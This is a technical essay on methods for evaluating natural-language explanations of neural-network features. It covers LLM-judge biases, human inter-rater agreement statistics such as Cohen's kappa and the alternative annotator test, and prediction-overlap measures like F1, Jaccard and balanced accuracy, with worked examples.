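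Bad labels are more common in some dictionaries than in others. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from a dictionary for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the activating examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanations were accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate explanation.

A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters filtered the data by reading each label alongside up to 12 activating examples, and only pairs that met a set standard went into the training and test sets. This deals with the worst labels, and 50 of the remaining pairs were generally sound when checked by hand. But the same model then judged whether new explanations matched the labels, without seeing the examples. If it misunderstands a certain kind of label, it could make the same mistake at both stages.

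Even a reasonable label can be worse than the explanation under test. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while Meng and colleagues' explainer described it as "forever". In the activating examples, the token with the highest activation is consistently "forever". A judge should answer yes to the lenient question for this pair, but that answer doesn't show that the new explanation is better.

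Even when neither explanation is a reference label, a match doesn't show that either is correct. Two runs given the same misleading examples can produce the same wrong explanation, and a perfect judge of meaning would correctly report that the explanations match.

### Order effects

Most research on order effects concerns judges that choose the better of two texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), each of four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict for between 24% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Judges also differ in which position they prefer and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured almost no order preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second text in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026),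 only GPT-5.4 had no clear order preference in either condition.

These results may not carry over to matching, which doesn't involve picking a winner. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) is closer to the task, because its models judged whether two sentences use the word "just" in the same sense. Swapping the order of the sentences hardly changed the average result. This suggests the models had no strong general preference for one order, but an average change near zero could hide shifts in opposite directions for individual pairs.

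In the two-way entailment test, the judge reads the pair in both orders, and a difference between its answers often shows which description is narrower. Ratings are harder to interpret when the rubric calls one explanation "expected" and the other "predicted". Two runs of the same pipeline have no expected answer, so the roles are arbitrary, and because the question is symmetric, swapping them should not change the rating.

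Swapping doesn't correct for the effect of where the difference appears within the texts. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) changed one detail in a document and asked judges how similar the two versions were. The scores depended on where the change was, even in documents of five sentences or fewer. They also rose when the surrounding text was unrelated to the change. Position matters little for a short explanation like "plural nouns", but more for one that describes a general pattern in three sentences and an exception in one clause.

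### Leniency and wording

Some leniency comes from the instructions, as with the rule for choosing 5, and some from the judge itself. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models score the quality of 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. The study used fairly weak judges to grade answers, so the size of the error may be different for explanations.

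Judges can also be too strict. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a small Qwen3 judge with a much larger one on whether two answers were equivalent. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but the small judge was more likely to reject rewordings that weren't obvious. In the self-explanation study, 11% of the zeros occurred because the judge rejected good explanations over slight differences from the label.

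Seemingly harmless changes in wording can also change the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, the judge from the self-explanation study, with two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. One told the model it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair evaluator and gave step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict changed for 3 of 10 questions. The sample was small and the contests were deliberately close, but comparing two explanations of one feature is often a close call too. Meng and colleagues' question differs from Farquhar and colleagues' much more than these two prompts differ from each other, because the two questions define a match differently.

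### A judge from the explainer's own family

Researchers also worry that a judge may favour text written by itself or a related model. *DIAL* (2026) lists this "self-enhancement" among the known biases of judges, along with preferences for answers in a particular position and for longer answers. There is little evidence relevant to explanations. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer labelled A for 21 of 29 questions, but it had also written those answers, so the experiment can't separate a preference for its own writing from a preference for the first position.

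When a judge model is related to the explainer, shared habits of description are probably a bigger risk for matching than favouritism. If one model wrote both explanations, there is no competing explainer for the judge to be biased against. But the judge and the explainer might both treat "technical terms" as informative, for example, and the judge would then accept two vague explanations as a match. When researchers compare several explainers against reference labels, a judge related to one of them could also match that explainer's phrasing to the labels more readily. A judge from another family reduces these risks, but different families can still share habits.

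### Consistency and accuracy

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it is given the same pair of explanations, and accurate if that verdict is right. A judge that always answers yes is perfectly consistent, but its answers provide no information about whether two explanations match.

Yagubyan measured consistency with a flip rate, the share of repeated trials that disagree with the most common verdict:

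flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of trials)

Over 50 trials per question, GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 13.9%. Ten of the 29 questions never produced a flip, while one had a flip rate of 56%. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output, lowered the average to 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the order may have caused some of the flips. Averaged over both judges in the experiment, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict.

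Voting removes random variation but leaves any constant bias in place. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) provides an example from video editing. Its judge gave the same verdict on 83% to 87% of repeated comparisons when the order of the videos stayed the same, but the results shifted dramatically when the order changed. Repeating the test in only one order would have made the judge look reliable.

A language model can score answers very consistently and still agree poorly with people. When each model scored Tiwari's answers three times, LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score every time for 97.3% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score, so the more consistent model was the less accurate one. Disagreement among the people can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two people's scores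 was 0.967. Adding a second model as a judge would not have exposed the problem, because the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores.

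## How well do human raters agree that two explanations match?

Researchers have rarely asked people whether two explanations match. In the two studies that came closest, raters agreed far more often than expected by chance. In most other human checks in interpretability, raters judge whether an explanation fits some examples. This doesn't show whether two explanations match, because explanations with different meanings, such as "common idioms" and "common idioms conveying positive sentiment", can fit the same examples.

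### Why people are the reference

No test shows whether "forever" means the same as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" in the way that running a program shows whether its code works. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) say in *AltRA-Test* that human judgment defines the correct answer in tasks like this. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) likewise call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability, and they accept language-model evaluators only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with people's.

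People can still be wrong about which texts two descriptions cover. Someone who accepts "plural nouns" and "nouns ending in s" as equivalent may not have thought of "children". One person's verdicts also don't show whether others would agree. Without an answer key, researchers usually look at how often independent raters agree, and whether they agree more often than expected by chance.

### Correcting for chance

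The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the raters gave the same answer. Expected agreement is the share they would reach if each rater gave each answer equally often as before but assigned the answers to items at random. If one rater labels a fraction a of the pairs as matches and the other labels a fraction b, expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa formula has the same form as the one for rescaling BERTScore, with expected agreement in place of the unrelated-pair baseline.

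Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of explanations drawn almost at random from two dictionaries, so that hardly any match. They agree that 1 pair matches and that 89 don't, and each accepts 5 pairs that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 90%. But each rater calls only 6% of the pairs matches, so the expected agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, and

kappa = (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

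The table compares this with a second made-up set, in which about half the pairs match.

| | Few matches | Half matches |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "match" | 1 | 45 |
| Only one says "match" | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says "match" | 89 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

In the first set, at least one rater saw a match in 11 pairs, and the raters agreed on only one of those. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from pairs of explanations that were obviously different.

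Real studies show the same contrast. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge's verdicts on 194 recorded web tasks matched the human consensus in 183 cases. Chance would have produced about half that agreement rate or a little more, and kappa was 0.89. Kappa was much lower in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar activation patterns into "parcels" and used a language model to describe each one. Three people checked 60 of the descriptions against activating examples. The majority passed 52, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.194. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to most verdicts falling in one category. If 85% of the individual verdicts were passes, for instance, a kappa of 0.194 would correspond to a raw agreement of just under 80%.

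A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because kappa also depends on what share of the pairs match. Two raters who each get a random 5% of pairs wrong will agree on 90.5% of pairs, however many truly match. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the pairs match and 0.25 if only 2% do. Kappas from two studies are hard to compare unless both report what share of their pairs the raters called matches.

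### The alternative annotator test

Even a high kappa doesn't establish that an LLM judge can replace a human rater, because there is no agreed threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items, and tests whether the judge agrees with the group about as well as the group's members do.

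The procedure leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge to the share who agree with the person left out. Whichever of the two has the higher share earns a point, and both earn a point if they tie. Suppose Ana, Ben and the judge call a pair a match and Carla doesn't. With Carla left out, Ana and Ben both agree with the judge and not with Carla, so only the judge earns a point. With Ana left out, she and the judge both earn a point because they gave the same answer.

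Averaging the points over all items gives ρ_judge and ρ_person. A t-test then checks whether

ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a judge. The judge passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split neurons into simpler directions, described each direction, and used two judges to evaluate the descriptions. They applied the test to both judges, using an ε of 0.15 and labels from three graduate students on 50 items per task.

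In the first task, the rater reads a text that activates a neuron and picks the description that explains it from five options, four of which belong to other neurons. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had an average ρ of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the people, and won against two of the three people. In the second task, the rater reads an activating text and decides which of two descriptions explains it better. Gemini-3-Flash had an average ρ of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for the people, and won against all three.

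Both judges passed, but both tasks compare descriptions with an example. Although the second task shows the rater two descriptions, a tie only means that they explain one text equally well. These results support using the judges to evaluate descriptions, but not to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

The test can also be too easy to pass when matches are rare. Suppose three people give identical labels to 100 pairs and call 5 of the pairs matches. A judge that always answers "no" has a ρ of 0.95, while each person has a ρ of 1. The gap of 0.05 is within an allowance of 0.15, so the judge passes without ever finding a match. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels like these.

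Omar and colleagues' newer test avoids the problem by using a chance-corrected measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for several raters and missing answers. The test replaces one person's answer on each item with the judge's, then checks whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. In the example, alpha falls from 1 to about 0.48, so the judge fails.

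Omar and colleagues ran their test on 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset. The judge passed in 71 of them with the default prompt and in 95 with its best prompt, so a judge can't be assumed to suit a new task. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share little judgment for the judge to preserve.

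### Comparing one text with another

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) measured how well a person and language models agree on whether a phrase fits a label, not on whether two explanations match. The paper describes each attention head (a type of component) in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with five phrases and a label that sums them up. For example, the phrases under the label "Animals" include "Image with a donkey" and "Image with leopard print patterns". Three language models judged whether each phrase fits its label, and one of the authors checked them by judging 100 phrases from three versions of CLIP. The kappas between the author and the language models were between 0.81 and 0.83.

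These values are high, but the question was whether a phrase belongs under a label. "Image with a penguin" belongs under "Animals" without meaning the same thing, so the phrases are more like examples than rival explanations. There was also only one rater, so there is no kappa between two people to compare with the judges' 0.82. The judges are as good as people if two people would reach 0.8 on these phrases, but fall well short if two people would reach 0.95.

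Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, came closer to testing whether two descriptions mean the same thing. They used small models trained to carry out known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program shows what each component does, so the researchers could write a reference description for it. Language-model agents then studied the components and wrote their own descriptions, which the raters scored against the references as 0 (incorrect), 1 (partially correct) or 2 (correct).

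Two people scored 68 descriptions, one by each of four agents for each of 17 components, without knowing which agent had written which. Their kappa was 0.83. It was 0.96 on a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the agent had correctly described the task of the whole model. The researchers then compared the lower of the two people's scores with the lower of two judges' scores. Those kappas were 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks, both below the agreement between the people.

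This is good evidence that people can compare descriptions consistently and that judges can come close to human raters. The kappas probably don't depend on a lopsided sample. The agents' average scores for component descriptions across the full benchmark were between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, so both good and bad descriptions were common.

However, the 68 descriptions share only 17 references, so an unusually clear or confusing reference counts four times. The references also describe exact steps in a program, so raters have less to disagree about than they would with a label like "technical terms". Khan and colleagues' raters would probably agree less often about explanations of features in an ordinary language model.

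### An audit without unrelated pairs

The other study that came close is Sun and colleagues' audit of parcels matched across two models, Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B-IT. To match a parcel, their software ranked the other model's parcels by the embedding similarity of their descriptions. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated the top five. The final score weighted the embedding similarity at 0.4 and the rating at 0.6.

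Three people with undergraduate training in computer science rated 100 of the resulting pairs from 0 to 3, where 2 means partly similar and 3 means highly similar or equivalent. They saw each parcel's name, description, keywords and activating examples, but not the software's scores. A high rating could therefore reflect similar examples even where the descriptions differed.

The average rating was 2.30. A majority of raters judged 53 pairs identical in function, 24 partly similar and 21 different, and 2 pairs had no majority. Fleiss' kappa for these categories was 0.657. The intraclass correlation for the ratings was 0.838, so about 84% of their variation came from differences between the pairs and the rest from the raters. It is higher than kappa partly because it counts a 2 (partly similar) and a 3 (identical) as a small disagreement, while kappa counts them as a full one.

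All 100 pairs were matches that the software had already reported, so the audit can estimate what share of reported matches people accept. That share is 77% if partial similarity is enough (95% confidence interval 68% to 84%) and 53% if the parcels must be identical. The raters rejected 21 pairs, so they weren't approving everything they were given.

The audit included no random pairs, so it can't show how far 77% is above chance. Many parcels have similar names, such as "Factual Retrieval Module", "Factoid Retrieval Module" and "Wikipedia Fact Retrieval", so raters might well call two of them partly similar even if the software had paired them at random. If raters accepted 10% of random pairs, the corrected figure would be (0.77 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.74. If they accepted half, it would be 0.54. The raters also never saw rejected candidates, so the audit can't reveal true matches that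 the software missed.

Sun and colleagues say they didn't design the audit to distinguish matched pairs from random ones. They made that comparison elsewhere, using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and it rated matched parcels as identical or partly similar much more often than random ones. But GPT-OSS-20B had also helped choose the matches. Mixing a few dozen random pairs into the human audit, without telling the raters, would have provided independent evidence.

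Across the audit's 100 pairs, the scores from the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had a rank correlation of 0.842 with the average human rating. Embedding similarity did nearly as well, at 0.789, perhaps because these descriptions are 100 to 200 words long and give an encoder more context than a short label does.

The judge's categories were much less reliable than its scores. They matched the human majority for 55 (56%) of the 98 pairs that had one, while answering "identical" every time would have matched 53. The judge's "identical" verdicts were reliable, with an average human rating of 2.96, but the human raters called many of its "partly similar" pairs identical or different. A researcher could reasonably use this judge to rank pairs, but not to report what percentage are partly similar.

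### How much people's own descriptions differ

People agree much less when they write descriptions than when they compare them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) contains the best-known collection of human descriptions, which covers neurons in seven image models. Crowd workers who had passed a short qualification test saw the images that activated a neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summarised everything in those regions in one sentence. Three workers described each neuron, typically spending about 30 seconds on each description.

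The instructions let each worker choose the level of detail, much as a prompt does for an explainer. Workers were also told that the regions might show one thing or several, so one person could name a common theme while another listed objects for the same regions.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) tried to use these descriptions as references for 103 neurons. They were so varied that the most generic description did best, and the single word "depiction" served as a baseline. The reason is geometric. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the vectors of three human descriptions, scaled to length 1, then the average cosine between them and a candidate v of length 1 is

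v · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃) / 3

An explanation's average similarity to the human descriptions is highest when its embedding v points in the same direction as the average of their embeddings. When three people mention different details, those details largely cancel out in the average, leaving what most image descriptions have in common. A word like "depiction" is close to that, although it fits every neuron equally well.

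The choice of encoder also changed which explainer looked best. Of the three explainers compared, the paper's own method ranked first and CLIP-Dissect last under BERTScore and one text encoder, but another encoder reversed the order. The paper concludes that researchers should not rely on these human descriptions to evaluate explanations. If two people describe the same neuron this differently from the same images, a difference in wording between two runs of an explainer is weak evidence that either run is wrong.

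Newer crowdsourced work has people judge descriptions instead of writing them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked workers whether a concept such as "lizard" was present in an image, which again compares a description with examples. Earlier studies had shown raters only the images that activated a neuron most, which can't reveal whether other images that fit the description activate it too. The researchers therefore sampled images from the whole dataset. Nine workers labelled each of 300 images, and about 13% of their answers were wrong, even though the concepts were clear.

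When true matches are rare, errors at that rate can lead raters to accept many pairs that don't match. Oikarinen and colleagues combine several answers using Bayes' rule, assuming that workers make errors independently. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a match by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. Suppose people comparing explanations made errors at the same rate, and 1 pair in 100 truly matched, so that the odds started at 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes and one "no" would raise the probability of a match to only 6%, but a majority vote would accept the pair. Even three "yes" votes would raise it to only 75%.

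Cost limits how many extra raters a study can use. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling their whole image dataset for one explanation, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. They reduced the cost of their full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining votes with Bayes' rule.

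## Can explanations be compared by what they predict?

A researcher can compare two explanations by checking whether they give the same predictions on each text. Comparing their scores isn't enough, because two explanations can score the same against a component's activations and still pick out completely different texts. Comparing predictions doesn't require the activations, but the result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Some tests also contain cues that let a scorer predict well without using the explanation.

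### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

The simulation score is the measure from OpenAI's neuron project, in which a scorer predicts an activation at every token. If a is the true activation at a token and p is the predicted one, the score is their Pearson correlation over all the tokens in the test:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a scorer can rate tokens from 0 to 10. The test texts are usually "top-and-random", a mix of the texts that activate the component most and texts chosen at random.

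The research group EleutherAI introduced two cheaper scores in 2024. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and says which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the formula for the fuzzing score, which is also a common choice for detection:

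balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active items answered "yes" + share of inactive items answered "no")

Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and so does always answering "yes". EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 with detection or fuzzing and $4,700 with simulation.

Each score misses different mistakes. Detection doesn't require the scorer to find the right token, so an explanation can do well by describing the right kind of text. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they must appear in can do well on fuzzing and less well on detection. They also found that fuzzing correlates with simulation more closely than their other scores do. Most of a feature's activations are zero, so simulating it mainly means finding the few tokens where they aren't.

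Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, defined a purity score, which measures whether a component's strong activations are specific to the description. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard the ambiguous texts. They then rank the rest by activation and compute the average precision:

purity = Σⱼ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) Pⱼ

Here Pⱼ is the share of the top j texts that fit the description, and Rⱼ is the share of all fitting texts that are among those top j. If three of five texts fit and they rank first, second and fourth, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. If they rank third, fourth and fifth because two unrelated texts activate the component more strongly, purity is 0.48.

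A good simulation score doesn't guarantee a good purity score. Puri and colleagues examined existing descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of the sample by simulation score had lower purity than the sample as a whole.

### Equal scores, different texts

All these scores compare an explanation with a component. To compare two explanations, it is tempting to score both and check whether the numbers match, but this can fail completely. Suppose a feature is active on the first four of ten texts, and a scorer uses explanations A and B to predict which ones:

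| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature is active | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Predicted from A | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Predicted from B | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Two of A's three texts are active, so its precision is 2/3. It covers two of the four active texts, so its recall is 1/2. F1, which combines the two as BERTScore does, is 0.57. B has the same precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy (0.67). But A and B have no text in common, so their predictions agree on only four of the ten texts. Two random choices of three texts would agree on 5.8 on average.

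Two explanations can both get a perfect score and still mean different things. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a neuron that is active only on pets and tests it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanations "dog" and "cat" both have a precision of 1 because the neuron is active on every picture that fits either one, even though no picture fits both.

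Two explanations with high recall must overlap on the active texts. If A and B each cover 90% of the active texts, at least 80% of the active texts are covered by both, because each explanation misses only 10%. If each covers less than 50%, they may have none in common. Recall puts no limit on how much they differ on inactive texts, where one explanation could wrongly cover sports reports and the other recipes.

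### What two simulation scores imply about each other

Simulation scores also limit how much two sets of predictions can differ. If we subtract the average from a list of activations or predictions and scale the result to length 1, the list becomes a vector, and the correlation of two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let θ₁ be the angle between the activations and A's predictions, and θ₂ the angle between the activations and B's predictions. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, applies a formula from spherical trigonometry to the remaining angle θ, the one between the two sets of predictions:

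cos θ = cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂ cos γ

The last factor, cos γ, can be anything from −1 to 1. The simulation scores r₁ and r₂ are the cosines of θ₁ and θ₂, so the correlation between the predictions must lie within the range

r₁r₂ ± √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

The middle of the range, r₁r₂, is the correlation when the two explanations' errors are unrelated to each other.

| Score of A | Score of B | Lowest possible correlation | With unrelated errors | Highest possible correlation |
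|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.95 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.63 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

Two explanations with different scores on the same texts must make different predictions, as the last row shows, but explanations with equal scores may also make different predictions. Equal scores don't even guarantee that the two sets of predictions are positively correlated unless the scores are above 0.71. This threshold follows from the condition in R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* that, for two positive scores, r₁² + r₂² must be greater than 1.

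A neuron with two unrelated meanings shows where that number comes from. Suppose it is equally active on names of fish and on tax terms, both equally rare. Given either "names of fish" or "tax terms" as the explanation, the scorer perfectly predicts half of the neuron's activity and misses the other half. Both are good partial explanations, with simulation scores of about 0.71, but the correlation between their predictions is about 0.

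Most real scores are too low for the bound to be useful. The 0.16 in the first row is the average score of GPT-4's simulations for a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's project. The 0.43 in the second row is the average for Neuronpedia's labels in the self-explanation study. Scores of 0.8 or more were rare in OpenAI's project.

The lower end of the range is a worst case, and predictions from two real explanations of the same component will usually agree more than that. But some of this agreement may come from the scorer. If the scorer tends to predict high activations for rare words and low ones for "the", whatever the explanation, its errors will be similar for both, and the correlation between the two sets of predictions will be higher than r₁r₂.

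### Comparing the texts that two explanations cover

The direct method is to have a scorer decide, for every text in a collection, whether it fits explanation A and whether it fits explanation B. If |A| is the number of texts that fit A, and |A ∩ B| is the number that fit both, two common measures of overlap are

F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

They always rank pairs in the same order, since the Jaccard overlap equals F1/(2 − F1). In the ten-text example, both are 0.

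Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this F1 in *Explaining Datasets in Words* to test a method for describing clusters of texts. They compared the method's descriptions with reference descriptions, and also had GPT-4 rate each pair as similar in meaning (1), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The table gives some of their results for 2,048 texts sampled from DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries. Each share is the percentage of texts that fit the description.

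| Reference | Share | New description | Share | GPT-4 rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artist | 7% | music | 12% | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| book | 8% | literary works | 7% | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| animal | 7% | a specific species of plant or animal | 14% | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| company | 8% | business and industry | 7% | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| building | 8% | historical buildings | 8% | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| athlete | 7% | sports | 7% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
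| film | 6% | film | 7% | 1 | 0.91 |

GPT-4's rating of 0.5 is reasonable for all six pairs that received it. But some of these "related" pairs have descriptions that cover mostly different texts, while others have descriptions that cover almost exactly the same ones, and a scale with only three options can't show that difference. In the same study, two methods for describing a collection of legislative bills had average F1 scores of 0.16 and 0.34, but average GPT-4 ratings of 0.47 and 0.49.

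Together with F1, the shares also show whether one description contains another. If every text about an animal also fit "a specific species of plant or animal", F1 would be 2 × 7/(7 + 14) = 0.67. The actual value is 0.65, so "animal" is almost entirely contained in the broader description. For "artist" and "music", an F1 of 0.37 means that about 3.5% of all texts fit both. That is half of the texts about artists and less than a third of those about music, so the two overlap but neither contains the other.

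These figures are specific to DBPedia. "Athlete" and "sports" have an F1 of 0.98 because nearly every DBPedia text about sports is about an athlete. In a newspaper, "sports" would also cover match reports, stadiums and transfer fees, so the F1 would be much lower.

The measurement is also noisy. "Film" and "film" score only 0.91, though perhaps partly because the table shortens the descriptions. Small differences in F1 therefore shouldn't count as differences in meaning. A language model also judges whether each text fits a description, and it may read a vague one such as "business and industry" more or less broadly than a person would.

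A random sample can also miss the rare texts on which two explanations differ. Suppose they differ only on texts that mention the year 2001, which make up one text in 10,000. A random sample of 2,048 texts has an 81% chance of containing none of them, in which case the two explanations would appear identical. If the feature itself is that rare, the sample will probably also contain no text that activates it, and F1 is undefined if no sampled text fits either explanation.

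Adding texts that activate the feature solves the second problem but can hide differences between the explanations. If all the added texts fit both explanations, they raise the measured overlap, even if the explanations cover very different texts among those that don't activate the feature.

### Why rare features need F1 or Jaccard overlap

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two explanations give the same prediction. It is as misleading for rare features as it is for human raters who see few matches. If explanations A and B each match one text in a thousand, with no texts in common, their predictions still agree on 99.8% of texts.

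Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for such measures. Both start with the correct labels for a concept, which show where it is present in the data. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

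Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on neurons in image and language models, and on simulated neurons. Only five passed, including F1, Jaccard overlap and Pearson correlation over randomly sampled data. For a few of the measures, the table gives the result of both tests and the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell noticeably.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
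| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 99.9% |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |

These failures affect the standard scores. Simulation usually uses top-and-random texts, and detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, so all three can miss explanations that are too broad.

This is because rare concepts have few positive labels to double. If a concept is present in a share q of all texts, doubling its positive labels mislabels q/(1 − q) of the texts without it, and balanced accuracy falls by half of that. For a concept in one text in 10,000, the drop is only 0.00005. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the concept is, because half of the positive labels are now wrong.

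Two very different explanations can have the same balanced accuracy. Paulo and colleagues put active texts at less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for each feature, so a million texts might include 100 active ones. An explanation that is right about 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.9, but it predicts that about 100,000 texts are active when only 90 of them are. In the worst case, two such explanations have no mistakes in common, and only 80 of the roughly 200,000 texts that at least one of them predicts are active are predicted by both.

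Real explanations probably cover far fewer inactive texts than this, but a small test can't confirm it. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random inactive texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or 30,000 wrongly covered texts per million.

Passing both checks doesn't prove that a measure is good, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. But the checks do give a reason to prefer F1 or Jaccard overlap to balanced accuracy or raw agreement when comparing the texts that two explanations cover. The ten-text example shows why the measure should compare the two predictions with each other rather than each with the activations.

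### Separating broad from narrow with close negatives

A close negative is an inactive text that resembles the active ones. A small test with close negatives can reveal differences between explanations that a test with random texts would miss. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

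Suppose a test has 100 active texts, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". It also has 100 inactive texts, which are either random texts without the word "stop" or close negatives such as "the bus stop". If the scorer applies each explanation perfectly, balanced accuracy is:

| Explanation | With random negatives | With close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
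| the word "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With random negatives, the broad explanation scores as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one. With close negatives, the broad explanation does no better than guessing. The overlap between the correct and broad explanations also falls, from an F1 of 1 on the texts with random negatives to 0.67 on those with close negatives.

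A larger random sample would also reveal the difference, but tests are usually small. EleutherAI drew 20 random inactive texts for each feature. If one text in a hundred contains "stop", there is only an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 does.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that don't activate a feature but are similar to ones that do, and report that these sentences are more effective at proving explanations wrong and expose biases in existing methods.

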